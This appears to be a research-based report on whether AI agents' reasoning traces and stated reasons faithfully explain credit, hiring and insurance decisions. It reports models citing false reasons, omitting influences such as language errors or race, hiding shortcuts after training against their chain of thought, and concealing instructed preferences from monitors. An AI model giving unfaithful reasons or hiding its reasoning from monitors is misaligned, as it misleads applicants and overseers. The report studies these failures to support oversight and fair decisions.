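METR's standard would be too loose for an adverse action notice. It accepted a trace that showed every major step, even if the trace was wrong about where the steps came from. In METR's example, a model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, when the instruction was actually in the clue. The trace passes because it includes all the arithmetic. A notice that gave the right calculation but attributed the figures to the wrong document could send the applicant to the wrong place to correct them.

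METR also built a detector that read a trace and judged whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the solutions where it had not. It caught about 99% of the cases with the simplest clues, though the traces never mentioned many of those clues. This may be partly because the problems were very hard, so a trace that reached the right answer without solving the problem looked odd. A trace that cites high debt and a new job as grounds for refusing a loan would not look odd.

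Other work supports METR's main point. Duzan and Stickland report that a Google DeepMind team found no unacknowledged influences when the model needed several steps of arithmetic to use the planted information. Duzan and Stickland's own result was weaker. They replaced the remark about the airline with a chain of facts: another company licenses the airline, that company hires a contractor for ground handling, and the contractor was fined for withholding overtime pay. The monitor then found the influence in 51% of the changed choices, up from 12% for the same details in simple form.

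A chain of six links was enough to force most of the models to write out their reasoning, but it took fifteen to force Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to do so. If this pattern continues, stronger models will be able to make more of their decisions without writing down what led to them.

A model's "monitorability" is how well someone can detect its behaviour by reading its trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found the leading models fairly monitorable across a broad set of tests. Its score is the share of problem cases that a monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears, so 1 is perfect. According to Duzan and Stickland,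 the models scored about 0.7 to 0.8 in OpenAI's tests. On the same scale, monitorability was only 0.16 for details mentioned in passing in the everyday choices.

Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured two other qualities. "Legibility" is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and "coverage" is whether the trace contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks. But coverage measures whether the stated reasoning is sufficient, so it is closer to the justificatory reading of the duty to give reasons than to the causal one. The loan trace could score well on coverage because a reader could reach a refusal from 41% debt and seven months in the job, even if the letter had been decisive.

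### Does a loan or claim decision require written steps?

Reasoning traces should be fairly informative about the parts of a decision that take several steps to work out. To get the 41% figure, the agent has to add up several monthly payments and divide the total by income, and it will usually write out this calculation or call a tool for it. The water-damage claim takes more steps, because the agent has to find the exclusion, estimate from the plumber's report how long the leak lasted, and check whether an endorsement restores cover.

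A model can rate a letter poorly, or treat a homeowner's two previous claims as suspicious, without step-by-step reasoning. METR gives the use of protected characteristics in reviewing a CV as an example of behaviour so simple that the trace may not show it. A trace is therefore most likely to omit the influences that matter most in discrimination law.

Even when a decision is complicated, its trace may leave out any fact that the agent could use without writing about it. For example, an agent may need ten written steps to work out whether an applicant meets the lending policy, and still let her spelling settle a borderline case without mentioning it.

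If the provider allows reasoning to be switched off, a lender can test whether the language errors affect the agent's decisions without it. If correcting the errors still lowers the refusal rate from, say, 90% to 50%, they can influence a decision without written reasoning, so the lender should not expect the trace to mention them. If the effect appears only when the agent reasons in writing, the trace is more likely to contain some sign of it.

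### Catching misconduct and stating reasons

Traces can be very useful for supervising an agent and still be unreliable as statements of reasons. Suppose an agent refuses 20,000 applicants in a year, 1,000 of them because of language errors. If a monitor detects that influence in only 16% of those 1,000 cases, as in the everyday choices, it will flag 160, enough to alert the lender, which can then test the agent and correct the fault for everyone. But if the lender had copied its reasons from the traces, the other 840 applicants would have received inaccurate notices, even though each has a right to accurate reasons.

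The monitors in these experiments usually had a description of the influence they were looking for, but an employee who prepares a notice from a trace does not know what might be missing.

False alarms are also less of a problem in supervision than in giving applicants reasons. If METR's detector performed as well on loans as on mathematics problems, it would catch 993 of the 1,000 cases and wrongly flag 722 of the other 19,000. The lender could rerun all 1,715 flagged applications and discard the false alarms, but it could not tell all the flagged applicants that their letters had counted against them, because this would be untrue for 722 of them.

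Arcuschin and colleagues similarly consider traces more useful for discounting unreliable outputs than for certifying that an output is correct. A trace that contains "she is probably foreign" is a good reason to stop a refusal and investigate, but the absence of such a sentence is much weaker evidence that the refusal was fair.

### Training a trace to look acceptable

A trace can lose even this value if developers train the model to write it in a particular way. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not work.

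Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the traces, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty was kept from affecting the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions.

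A trace meant for customers invites this kind of training because the vendor would want it to be polite and free of remarks that could lead to a lawsuit. Suppose the vendor trains a loan agent with a grader that deducts points whenever the trace mentions an applicant's writing style. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer considering the style or by no longer mentioning it. The grader scores only the trace, so it rewards both equally. After training, the vendor could present thousands of traces that don't mention writing style as evidence of fairness, although the agent might be refusing the same applicants as before.

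OpenAI had already found a similar effect in 2025. *CoT Monitoring* reports that a language model monitoring an agent can catch shortcuts in coding tasks far better if it reads the agent's traces than if it sees only the agent's actions and outputs. When the researchers used the monitor in training, a little pressure from it made agents more capable and better behaved. But according to Duzan and Stickland's summary, training against the monitor also led agents to hide their intentions.

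Training that ignores the trace can also reduce faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding models only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy. A lender that trained an agent only on which past borrowers repaid would give it a similar incentive, because that training doesn't reward an accurate account of its reasons.

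A lender that rents its model cannot see how the provider trained it. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for accidentally exposing traces to training pressure several times. It warns that this can make misbehaviour harder to recognise, and that later models may have the same problem if developers use the affected models' traces to start their training. It also says that Anthropic does not rely heavily on traces when it assesses risk. A lender that sent traces to customers would be relying on them much more.

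Instructions can change what a model writes in its trace without any training. Research cited by Duzan and Stickland found that reasoning models struggle to control what they write in their traces, which makes deliberate concealment harder. But Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any other current model. If a lender instructed such a model not to mention an applicant's nationality, the trace might omit it even if it influenced the decision.

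### What a summary adds and loses

Most lenders would see only a summary of the trace. If the trace omitted something that influenced the answer, the summary can't recover it, and the summary may also leave out influences that the trace did mention.

Duzan and Stickland had to use summaries of the reasoning traces for the three Claude models. When the monitor missed an influence on those models, they could not tell whether the original trace had omitted it or the summarizer had cut it. The effect is the same for a lender that has only the summary.

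The same experiment suggests that summaries keep long chains of reasoning fairly well. When the Claude models had to trace the fifteen links between the airline and the fined contractor, the monitor found the influence in 76% of Opus 4.5's changed choices and 63% of Sonnet 4.5's, compared with 6% for each model with the simple remark. A summarizer is likely to keep a step that takes up much of the trace, but less likely to keep a brief reaction to a badly written letter.

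Even so, a trace summary may be a better source than the stated rationale, which the model writes for the reader. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers from 12 open models that had followed a planted hint. In 55.4% of cases only the trace acknowledged the hint, and in 11.8% neither the trace nor the answer shown to the user did. A lender that kept only the final answers would therefore have missed the hint in about two-thirds of cases, and the full traces would have revealed it in most of those. The hints were conspicuous, so a lender should expect more omissions when the influence is subtler, such as a few mistakes in a covering letter.

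## Do models state their real reasons when they decide about people?

Most hint experiments use quiz questions. Fewer use loan applications, CVs and benefit cases, which are closer to the decisions the law covers. In one experiment that closely resembles the loan case, the model refused a loan application after researchers added language errors to it, and the reason given in its trace was the applicant's credit score.

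### Searching for factors that traces leave out

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) describe that refusal in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Most tests for bias start from a list of suspects, such as race and sex. This one searches for suspects automatically:

1. OpenAI's o3 model reads 30 sample applications and proposes features that might sway a biased person. It does not see the tested model's answers.
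2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it.
3. The tested model reasons about each version and decides.
4. A statistical test checks whether decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other.
5. A further model reads the traces from the flipped pairs and checks whether they cite the feature as a ground for the decision.

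The researchers report a feature as an unstated influence if it passes the statistical test and the traces cite it in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. They tested seven models on 2,500 synthetic loan applications, 1,336 CVs and 1,500 university applications. These are the main results for loans.

| Difference between the two versions | Model | Rise in approval rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
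| Flawless English instead of frequent errors | Gemma 3 27B | 4.8 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1 |
| Formal instead of casual wording | Gemma 3 27B | 4.4 |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 3.3 |
| Female instead of male applicant | Five of the seven models | 1.7 to 2.8 |
| Minority instead of majority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0 |
| Minority instead of majority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |

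In the example, Li Wei, a fictional dental hygienist who earns $55,816, wants $3,064 for legal expenses. Her credit score is 584 and her debts take 13.3% of her income. When her application was written in flawless English, Gemma 3 12B cautiously approved it and cited her low debt and stable profession. When it contained frequent errors, the model refused it and wrote that her credit score was too low, though the score was the same both times. Across all the pairs of applications where changing this feature flipped the decision, the traces cited language errors only 1% of the time.

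The credit score was probably also a real reason, since the model treated it as a weakness in both versions. A notice that gave only the score would therefore name a factor the model considered but omit the one that changed the decision.

However, a single pair cannot establish that the errors caused the refusal. The model answered each version once, at a setting that lets its answers vary. The published figures imply that, out of 2,191 pairs, Gemma approved only the flawless version about 150 times and only the version with errors about 70 times. The two numbers should be roughly equal if the errors made no difference, so the gap is good evidence that they affected decisions across the whole set. But if chance flips decisions equally often in both directions, it also explains about 70 of the 150 refusals that look like Li Wei's. A lender that owed her a notice would have to rerun her application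 many times to find out whether her refusal was due to the errors or to chance.

The average effect is also much smaller than the 55 points in the hypothetical loan case, presumably because finances determine the outcome for most applicants. Still, 3.5 points would mean 350 additional refusals in 10,000 applications with this many errors.

To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants because of certain features and to hide this in its reasoning. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. In four of five repeat runs of the loan search on Gemma 3 12B, it found the effect of English proficiency. The method's main weakness is that the rewriting can change more than the intended feature. An automatic check discarded 42% of the proposed features for this reason, but some flawed pairs may have passed it.

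The results probably understate the problem for lenders, because the method counts a factor as mentioned even when the trace dismisses it. Grok 4.1 Fast often speculated about applicants' backgrounds and then, in loan cases, called them irrelevant to underwriting. A lender that took its reasons from such a trace would leave the applicant's background out of the notice, even if it had affected the decision.

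### Hiring decisions that flip with a name

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models CVs that differed only in signals of race or sex, such as names. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt was short and generic, the differences between groups stayed close to zero with these instructions. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

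They examined 63 CVs on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed. None of the traces mentioned either characteristic. As with Li Wei, some of these decisions may have flipped by chance, in which case it was accurate to leave race and sex out of the trace. But the model selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 points more often in this setting, so chance is unlikely to explain all 63.

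Small changes to the prompt also removed the gaps or brought them back. When GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to answer yes or no immediately, Meta's description of its culture produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned first, and returned when the top-10% instruction was added. An employer that tested its agent before adding such an instruction could have found no bias.

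### Mortgage decisions that look fair

A model can also treat groups equally and still carry information about race that could affect its decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann tested Gemma 3 12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for names associated with Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with white names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one.

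The researchers then examined the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its 48 layers produces as it processes text. The average difference between the activations for Black and white names grew through almost all of the layers, then nearly vanished in the last one. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations for 32 approved applicants with white names. The largest multiple turned almost all of the approvals into refusals when added in some of the middle layers. Adding differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect. Subtracting a multiple of the original difference from the activations for refused applicants with Black names rarely produced approvals.

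The strongest setting multiplied the difference by 40. The ordinary difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so no real application would push the model that far. The experiment shows that the model could use race, but the matched applications suggest that it normally did not. A lender does not have to list a factor that did not change the decision, even if the model represented it internally. The model also had to answer with a single letter, so there was no trace to compare with the decision.

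Tripathy and Buckmann also had a second model search for lending instructions that would reduce approvals for Black names without mentioning race. One instruction it found was to judge social credibility partly by the applicant's name. On 500 new pairs, this led to approval rates of 37.6% for white names and 10.0% for Black names. No careful lender would write that instruction, but a lender could in good faith write something like another one the model found, which favoured careers and home areas typical of the lender's most stable past borrowers. That instruction still led to approval rates of 15.6% for white names and 7.8% for Black names. Lenders should therefore repeat their tests whenever they change the instructions.

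### Naming the three factors that mattered most

An adverse action notice lists a few principal reasons. In *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues at the US bank BNY tested models on a task with much the same format. They gave the models 100 synthetic client profiles, each with 18 facts such as age, income and financial goals. The models had to match each client with one of 13 financial advisers and name the three facts that most influenced the choice. The prompt even told them to consider whether changing a fact would change the outcome. The researchers then changed one fact at a time to a very different value and recorded how often the recommendation changed.

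| Fact changed | Share of trials in which the recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| The one the model named first | 73% |
| The one it named second | 58% |
| The one it named third | 48% |
| The most influential one it did not name | 70% |

These are averages over eight set-ups, which included Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The named facts usually mattered, but in about half of the trials the recommendation stayed the same after a drastic change to the third one. In 58% of responses, an unnamed fact had more influence than the weakest of the three named ones. The 58% figure is probably somewhat too high, because each fact had only three trials and the most influential of fifteen unnamed facts can easily outscore the least influential of three named ones by chance.

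The models' stated reasons were much more accurate in aggregate than in individual cases. Across all the profiles, the facts they named most often tended to be the ones that most affected their choices, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Within a single response, the order of the three listed facts correlated with their measured effects at only 0.35. A lender could therefore learn from such lists which facts generally affect its agent's decisions most and still send many applicants the wrong reasons.

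*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more encouraging results, finding that models' explanations of their own answers help predict what the models will do in other cases. It attributes most of the failures it found to difficulty putting the relevant considerations into words, and few to attempts to obscure social bias. That distinction might help a lender accused of deliberate discrimination, but it would not make an incomplete notice accurate.

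### What a model says about a factor and the weight it gives it

*Digital Gatekeepers* (Mao and Zhao, 2025) compares what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote about their priorities in immigration cases with the choices they made. Each model made 10,000 choices between pairs of fictional applicants for admission to the United States. The applicants varied in nine characteristics, including education, job plans, sex and country of origin. The researchers estimated the weight of each characteristic from these choices, and separately asked the models which characteristics mattered and why.

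The answers were broadly right about the most influential factor, the applicant's job plans, but wrong about sex. GPT-3.5 wrote that gender should not influence immigration decisions, yet both models favoured women. The researchers estimated that, between a man and a woman who were otherwise identical, GPT-4 would choose the woman about 63% of the time and GPT-3.5 about 58%. Sex carried little weight compared with job plans, so it would rarely decide between very different applicants, but it could easily decide a close case.

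For country of origin, the mismatch was reversed. GPT-4 wrote that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need additional scrutiny because of security concerns. But in its choices, Iraqi applicants did at least as well as those from any of the other nine countries. Someone who read only the explanation would have suspected a bias against Iraqis that the choices did not show.

These are old models, and the explanations were general statements, not reasons for particular decisions. The explanations are closer to a European lender's description of its system, given before it decides, than to an adverse action notice. A lender that asked its agent to draft such a description could misinform every applicant in the same way.

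### True reasons that lead to a second refusal

An explanation can give a genuine reason for a refusal without helping the applicant get a different decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) gives the example of a family that applies for public housing but has assets over the $100,000 limit and already owns a suitable home. Under the federal rules, either fact is enough for a refusal. Gemma 4 12B explained the refusal by citing the assets and the correct regulation. If the family reduced its assets and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

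In this experiment, fixed rules made the decision and the language model only explained it, so Arunkumar could calculate exactly which changes would help. Leaving aside what the person asked for, several minimal sets of facts may each be enough for a refusal. Changing the facts named in the explanation can reverse the refusal only if they include at least one fact from every such set. In the housing case, one set contains the assets and another contains the home. The explanation names only the assets, so it offers no recourse, because changing them would leave the second set intact.

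Arunkumar tested 20 models on refusals under seven sets of rules. Three sets came from US programmes for food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the rest came from software that controls access to computer systems. Arunkumar gave the models the rules and asked for an explanation of two to four sentences. The 11 smaller models explained 420 refusals, half of which had more than one reason. The other nine models explained only the refusals with more than one reason. The table below shows how often the explanation named enough facts that changing them in some way would reverse the refusal. The table leaves aside what the person asked for, so it counts a few of the refusals with more than one reason as having only one.

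| Independent reasons for the refusal | 11 smaller open models | 4 open models with more reasoning | 5 leading commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are close to the best available, rarely failed unless the applicant had at least four separate problems. The weaker models did much better when asked for every rule that caused the refusal. Gemma 3 12B, for example, improved from 23% to 84% on refusals with several reasons.

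The measure is generous because it counts an explanation as successful if any change to the facts it names would reverse the refusal, even a change the explanation doesn't suggest. Arunkumar also had 13 of the models write directly to the applicant, then made exactly the changes they proposed. Depending on the model, those changes reversed the refusal in only 8% to 56% of cases.

Checking whether the stated reasons are true does not catch this problem. When GPT-6 Luna rated explanations for correctness, it rated a useful explanation above a useless one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it rated whether acting on the explanation would work, it did so 97% of the time. An employee who reviews draft notices could make the same mistake by confirming that the debt ratio is right without asking whether lower debt would have been enough.

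The explanations also depended on access to the rules. Without them, Gemma 4 31B fell from 97% to 58%. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* found a similar weakness when models had to guess which factors mattered most to a separate credit-scoring model. Their guesses generally agreed poorly with the calculated ranking unless the prompt supplied a ranking.

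### Which legal requirement each failure would breach

The experiments contain four kinds of failure, and the law does not treat them alike.

| Failure | Example from the loan case | Requirement at stake |
|---|---|---|
| A factor used but not named | The letter tipped the decision, but the notice gives only debt and time in the job | Regulation B's duty to give the principal reasons; in Europe, the duty to explain which data the firm used and how |
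| A factor named but not used | The notice gives time in the job, but the agent would have treated her the same after ten years there | Regulation B's rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors actually considered; in Europe, the duty to describe the procedure "actually applied" |
| A true factor with the wrong weight | The notice presents debt as the main problem, but the inquiries mattered more | Regulation B, if a principal reason drops off the list; in Europe, the duty to explain how the firm used the data |
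| Advice that would not help | She pays down her debt and is refused again because of her new job | Regulation B, if the notice left out a reason that was enough by itself; in Europe, the duty to explain, if the lender told her that lower debt would have changed the result |

Omitting a factor that changed the decision is the clearest breach, since, as Shanklin and colleagues read it, the commentary to Regulation B requires reasons that are accurate about the model itself. A factor that the agent read but gave no weight was not a principal reason, even if the agent "considered" it in a sense.

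Errors about how much each reason counted matter less in US credit law than the experiments might suggest. Regulation B does not require the lender to rank the principal reasons, so a notice that lists the right four in the wrong order would comply. But if the agent's ranking is unreliable, it can easily swap the fourth and fifth reasons, and the notice may then omit the one that mattered.

US credit law also does not require the lender to give advice. Bad advice usually points to a missing reason, as in the housing case, but a lender can comply fully and still leave an applicant without recourse. If six separate problems each justified the refusal, a notice that followed the commentary's guidance and listed four would not tell the applicant enough to get the loan. Employer health plans must tell members what further material they could submit, so a plan that asked for a missing scan when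 it would have refused the treatment anyway would waste the member's effort.

### From constructed applications to deployed agents

None of these experiments observed an agent working at a real lender or insurer. The models read one complete application or profile and answered, whereas a deployed agent also follows a detailed policy, looks things up and reads documents of uneven quality. A strict policy leaves less room for a badly written letter to affect the decision, but more documents give the agent more details to react to.

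Some of the applications were implausible. One synthetic loan applicant was a janitor who earned $156,564 and wanted $115,486 for a motorcycle. Claude Sonnet 4 treated his income as a possible sign of fraud and refused the loan when the application described him as Caucasian, but called the income strong and approved the loan when it described him as African American. An implausible application gives a model more freedom to choose which facts to emphasise than most real ones would. The language test was also more extreme than the loan case, since it compared flawless English with frequent errors throughout the application.

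The exact percentages are therefore a poor guide to what a particular lender's agent will do. Most of the models are also more than a year old, and the direction of a bias may change with the model or the prompt. Failure to find a bias is also weak evidence that none exists. Arcuschin and colleagues reported no unstated effect of English proficiency for GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4, but at their usual sample sizes the method could reliably detect only differences of about 4 to 5 points or more. It also tests only the features that o3 proposes.

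The omissions themselves are more likely to carry over. They occurred in several tasks and in models from different companies, even when the prompt told the model not to discriminate. They also fit the earlier finding that traces are least informative about factors a model can use without working through them in writing.

No published experiment seems to test whether a model's stated reason for denying an insurance claim or prior authorisation request is the real one. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tests how well models adjudicate claims, and *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) assesses the fairness of one company's product. An agent could do well on both measures and still give a reason that isn't the real one, as in the water-damage claim where the homeowner's earlier claims changed the outcome. The loan and hiring results are probably most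 relevant to judgements such as whether a treatment is medically necessary, and less relevant to claims that depend on a fixed number of days.

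## Can an agent be built so that its stated reasons are the ones it used?

A lender that cannot rely on its agent's trace has two main options. It can restrict the agent's inputs or the decisions it can make, so that unstated factors cannot affect the outcome, or it can let the agent decide freely and then measure which factors affected its decision. Developers can also train a model to produce better explanations or require it to cite a record for every fact. The table describes five such designs.

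| Design | What makes the decision | Where the stated reasons come from | What the design guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | A scorecard or set of rules, applied to facts that the agent extracts | The rule | The reasons are the factors that counted under the rule |
| Findings first | A model that sees only a short list of findings | The list | Nothing outside the list directly influenced the final step |
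| Tested reasons | The agent, with the whole file | The trace, checked by reruns | Nothing in advance, but the lender gets a measured effect for each factor it tests |
| Trained explanations | An agent whose training rewarded accurate explanations | The agent's own explanation | Nothing in a particular case, only better accuracy on average |
| Linked records | The agent, with the whole file | Claims that each point to a source record | The stated facts match the records |

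### The agent extracts the facts and a fixed rule decides

In the loan case, the agent would read the documents and fill in a form with the applicant's monthly debt payments, her income, the start date of her job and her number of recent inquiries. The lender's software would then apply a scorecard. The form has no field for the covering letter, so its language errors could not lower her score. The lender could draw the reasons from the scorecard as lenders do now, with points or Shapley values, and use a language model only to word them.

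Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the rules that made the decision. When three of the smaller models received a complete list of the reasons the rules had produced, on average 95% of their explanations named enough facts that changing them would reverse the refusal. Asking the same models what the person should change, without giving them the list, made almost no difference.

The extracted facts can still be wrong. If the agent counts a car loan twice, the notice will correctly identify debt as the reason for the refusal, but the debt figure will be false. The applicant can spot that error and dispute it. Errors are harder to see when a field on the form calls for judgement, such as "stability of employment, from 1 to 5" instead of "months in current job". The language errors could lower that rating, and the notice would then wrongly list her employment as the reason. The form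 should therefore include only facts that a clerk could copy from a document.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria that partly follows this design. Claude Opus 4.8 turned the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules that experts could inspect and correct, then checked 11 real applications against each rule. It caught 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy and found some that the bank's staff had overlooked, but it also raised false alarms. It missed one exception because it could not tell whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or to an earlier one. The model, rather than ordinary software, judged whether each application met each rule, so the reasons it gave for a verdict could be as unfaithful as any other stated rationale.

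The system in *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (Hölter, Geis and colleagues, 2026) gives more of the work to software. It uses a language model only to judge whether the doctor's notes support each item on a medical bill. Software checks dates, quantities and conflicts between items, then derives the outcome from all the findings. This prevents contradictions such as one in which Qwen3 14B, doing the whole task alone, found that a billed item was missing from the fee catalogue but still approved the bill.

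On 36 invented cases, two models gave more correct outcomes with the system than on their own, and two gave fewer. MedGemma 27B improved from 19 correct outcomes to 22 and wrongly approved 5 bills instead of 14, but Gemma 4 31B fell from 35 correct outcomes to 28. The comparison also changed the prompts and required evidence for each finding, so it does not isolate the effect of fixed rules on accuracy.

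For a lender, the main drawback would be that the scorecard ignores some relevant information. If an applicant writes that she will sell her car next month and repay half her debt, an agent deciding by itself could take that into account, but the scorecard has no field for it. No published trial seems to have combined a consumer credit scorecard with an agent that extracts facts, so nobody knows how much accuracy a lender would lose.

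### A second model sees only the findings

A lender that wants more flexibility than a scorecard allows could split the decision into two steps. First, an agent reads the whole file and writes a short list of findings. Then a model that sees only this list makes the decision. If the list contains only the applicant's debt and her time in her job, the spelling in her letter cannot directly affect the second step.

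Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, tested a version of this idea:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A helper model lists the facts in the question and deletes those that the explanation did not credit.
3. The original model answers the shortened question without seeing its first response.

They illustrate the problem with earlier research in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job 100 times. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes, it chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. None of its explanations gave sex as a reason. Under the new method, the model would have to choose again without knowing either candidate's sex.

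The method therefore changes the decision to fit the explanation. In the loan case, the agent would decide again using only the applicant's debt and her seven months in the job. If it now approved the loan, the lender would no longer have to give her reasons for a refusal.

No unstated fact can influence the final answer if the helper model makes no mistakes and the second explanation cites the same facts as the first. But if the second explanation cites only debt, time in the job becomes an unstated influence.

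Luo and colleagues measured the correlation between each fact's effect and how often the explanations credited it. For quiz questions with a planted hint, the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen3.5 9B and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B. The results were less clear for questions designed to provoke social stereotypes, which are closer to lending. Gemma improved from 0.62 to 0.82, but Qwen stayed at about 0.78. Qwen's explanations credited different facts each time it answered the same question, so the facts the helper deleted also varied.

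The method also does not address reasons that had no effect. But when the researchers combined it with a technique for answering each part of a question separately, the number of such reasons fell from 25 to 12 for Qwen3.5 27B.

A lender's explanation of a refusal usually lists only what counted against the applicant. Deleting everything else would also delete favourable evidence, such as ten years of on-time payments, and so make a second refusal more likely. The lender would need to list the findings in her favour as well as those against her.

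Even then, the agent that writes the list has read the letter. If the letter's language errors lead it to leave out her payment record, the second model will refuse her for reasons that look complete. Luo and colleagues identify a similar weakness in earlier methods that break a question into parts, because the model sees the whole question when it chooses the parts. A lender could require the same findings in every case, which would make the design more like a scorecard. It could also correct the language errors in the letter and check whether the list changes. No published experiment seems to have tested this kind of two-step design on credit or insurance decisions.

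### Testing the reasons of an agent that decides freely

If the lender does not want to restrict its agent, it can use counterfactual tests to check the agent's stated reasons after a refusal. The figures below are invented and replace those used earlier for the loan case. The agent decides the application 100 times as filed and 100 times with each of three changes.

| Version of the application | Refusals in 100 runs | Effect of the change (percentage points) | Standard error | 95% range for the effect |
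|---|---|---|---|---|
| As filed | 90 | | | |
| Debt payments take 28% of income, not 41% | 80 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.2 to 19.8 |
| Four years in the job, not seven months | 85 | 5 | 4.7 | −4.1 to 14.1 |
| Language errors in the letter corrected | 35 | 55 | 5.6 | 44.0 to 66.0 |

The trace lists debt and time in the job as the grounds and never mentions language. A notice based on it would omit the main factor and include one with no demonstrated effect.

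The standard error shows how much an effect would typically vary by chance if the lender repeated the test. With *n* runs of each version and refusal rates *p* and *q*, it is

√[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ *n*]

For time in the job, *p* is 0.90, *q* is 0.85 and *n* is 100, which gives 0.047, or 4.7 points. The measured effect is hardly larger, at 5 points. If time in the job made no difference, two sets of 100 runs would still differ by five or more refusals about a third of the time. But the true effect could also be as large as 14 points, so the test does not show that her time in the job was irrelevant. The lender would need nearly 700 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points.

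The effect of debt is twice its standard error, which would be statistically significant by the usual test if the lender had tested only debt. But testing more factors makes it more likely that one will look important by chance. With a standard correction for testing three factors, the effect would no longer be significant.

The 10-point effect may also understate how much debt matters, because the letter may be enough for a refusal whatever the applicant owes. Suppose the lender lowers the debt in the version with the corrected letter, and refusals fall from 35 to 5. Debt then has a 30-point effect, which makes a good case for listing both factors in the notice. Whether to list both depends on what the lender means by a principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues suggest that people who test explanations report and justify such choices so that others can challenge them.

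### What reruns can miss and what they cost

The lender in the illustration discovered the letter's effect only because it tested something the trace did not mention. Testing only the stated reasons would have shown one borderline effect and one unclear one. The lender could still have noticed that something was missing by changing both stated reasons together. If the agent still refused the applicant 75 times out of 100 with low debt and four years in the job, something else in the file must have been responsible.

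The lender then has to find the unstated influence. It can remove or rewrite the documents in the agent's log one by one, or use an automated search like the one that found the effect of language errors on Gemma's loan decisions. Neither approach covers everything, and a lender might never think to test the order in which the agent opened the documents.

The edits need checking, because almost any change to a text can affect a model's answer. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had models choose between options such as films, each described in a short profile, and state which option they had ruled out and why. When the stated reason was that a profile lacked a fact, such as the date of a director's death, Rastogi added a sentence supplying one and asked again. This changed the models' choices significantly more than adding an irrelevant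 sentence of similar length in only one of three sets of experiments. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence changed more choices when Rastogi added it to the profile the model had criticised than to one the model had not mentioned.

A lender should therefore compare the corrected letter with a control letter, rewritten just as heavily but with the errors left in. If the control alone lowered refusals from 90 to 80, only 45 of the 55 points would be due to the errors.

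The corrected letter must also state the same facts as the original. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which examined decisions on rewritten complaints, used two language models to compare each original with its rewrite. Without access to the decisions, the models listed every change in amounts, dates, responsibility and the remedy requested, and rated whether each change could reasonably affect the outcome. The study also checked whether the dollar amounts and years matched exactly.

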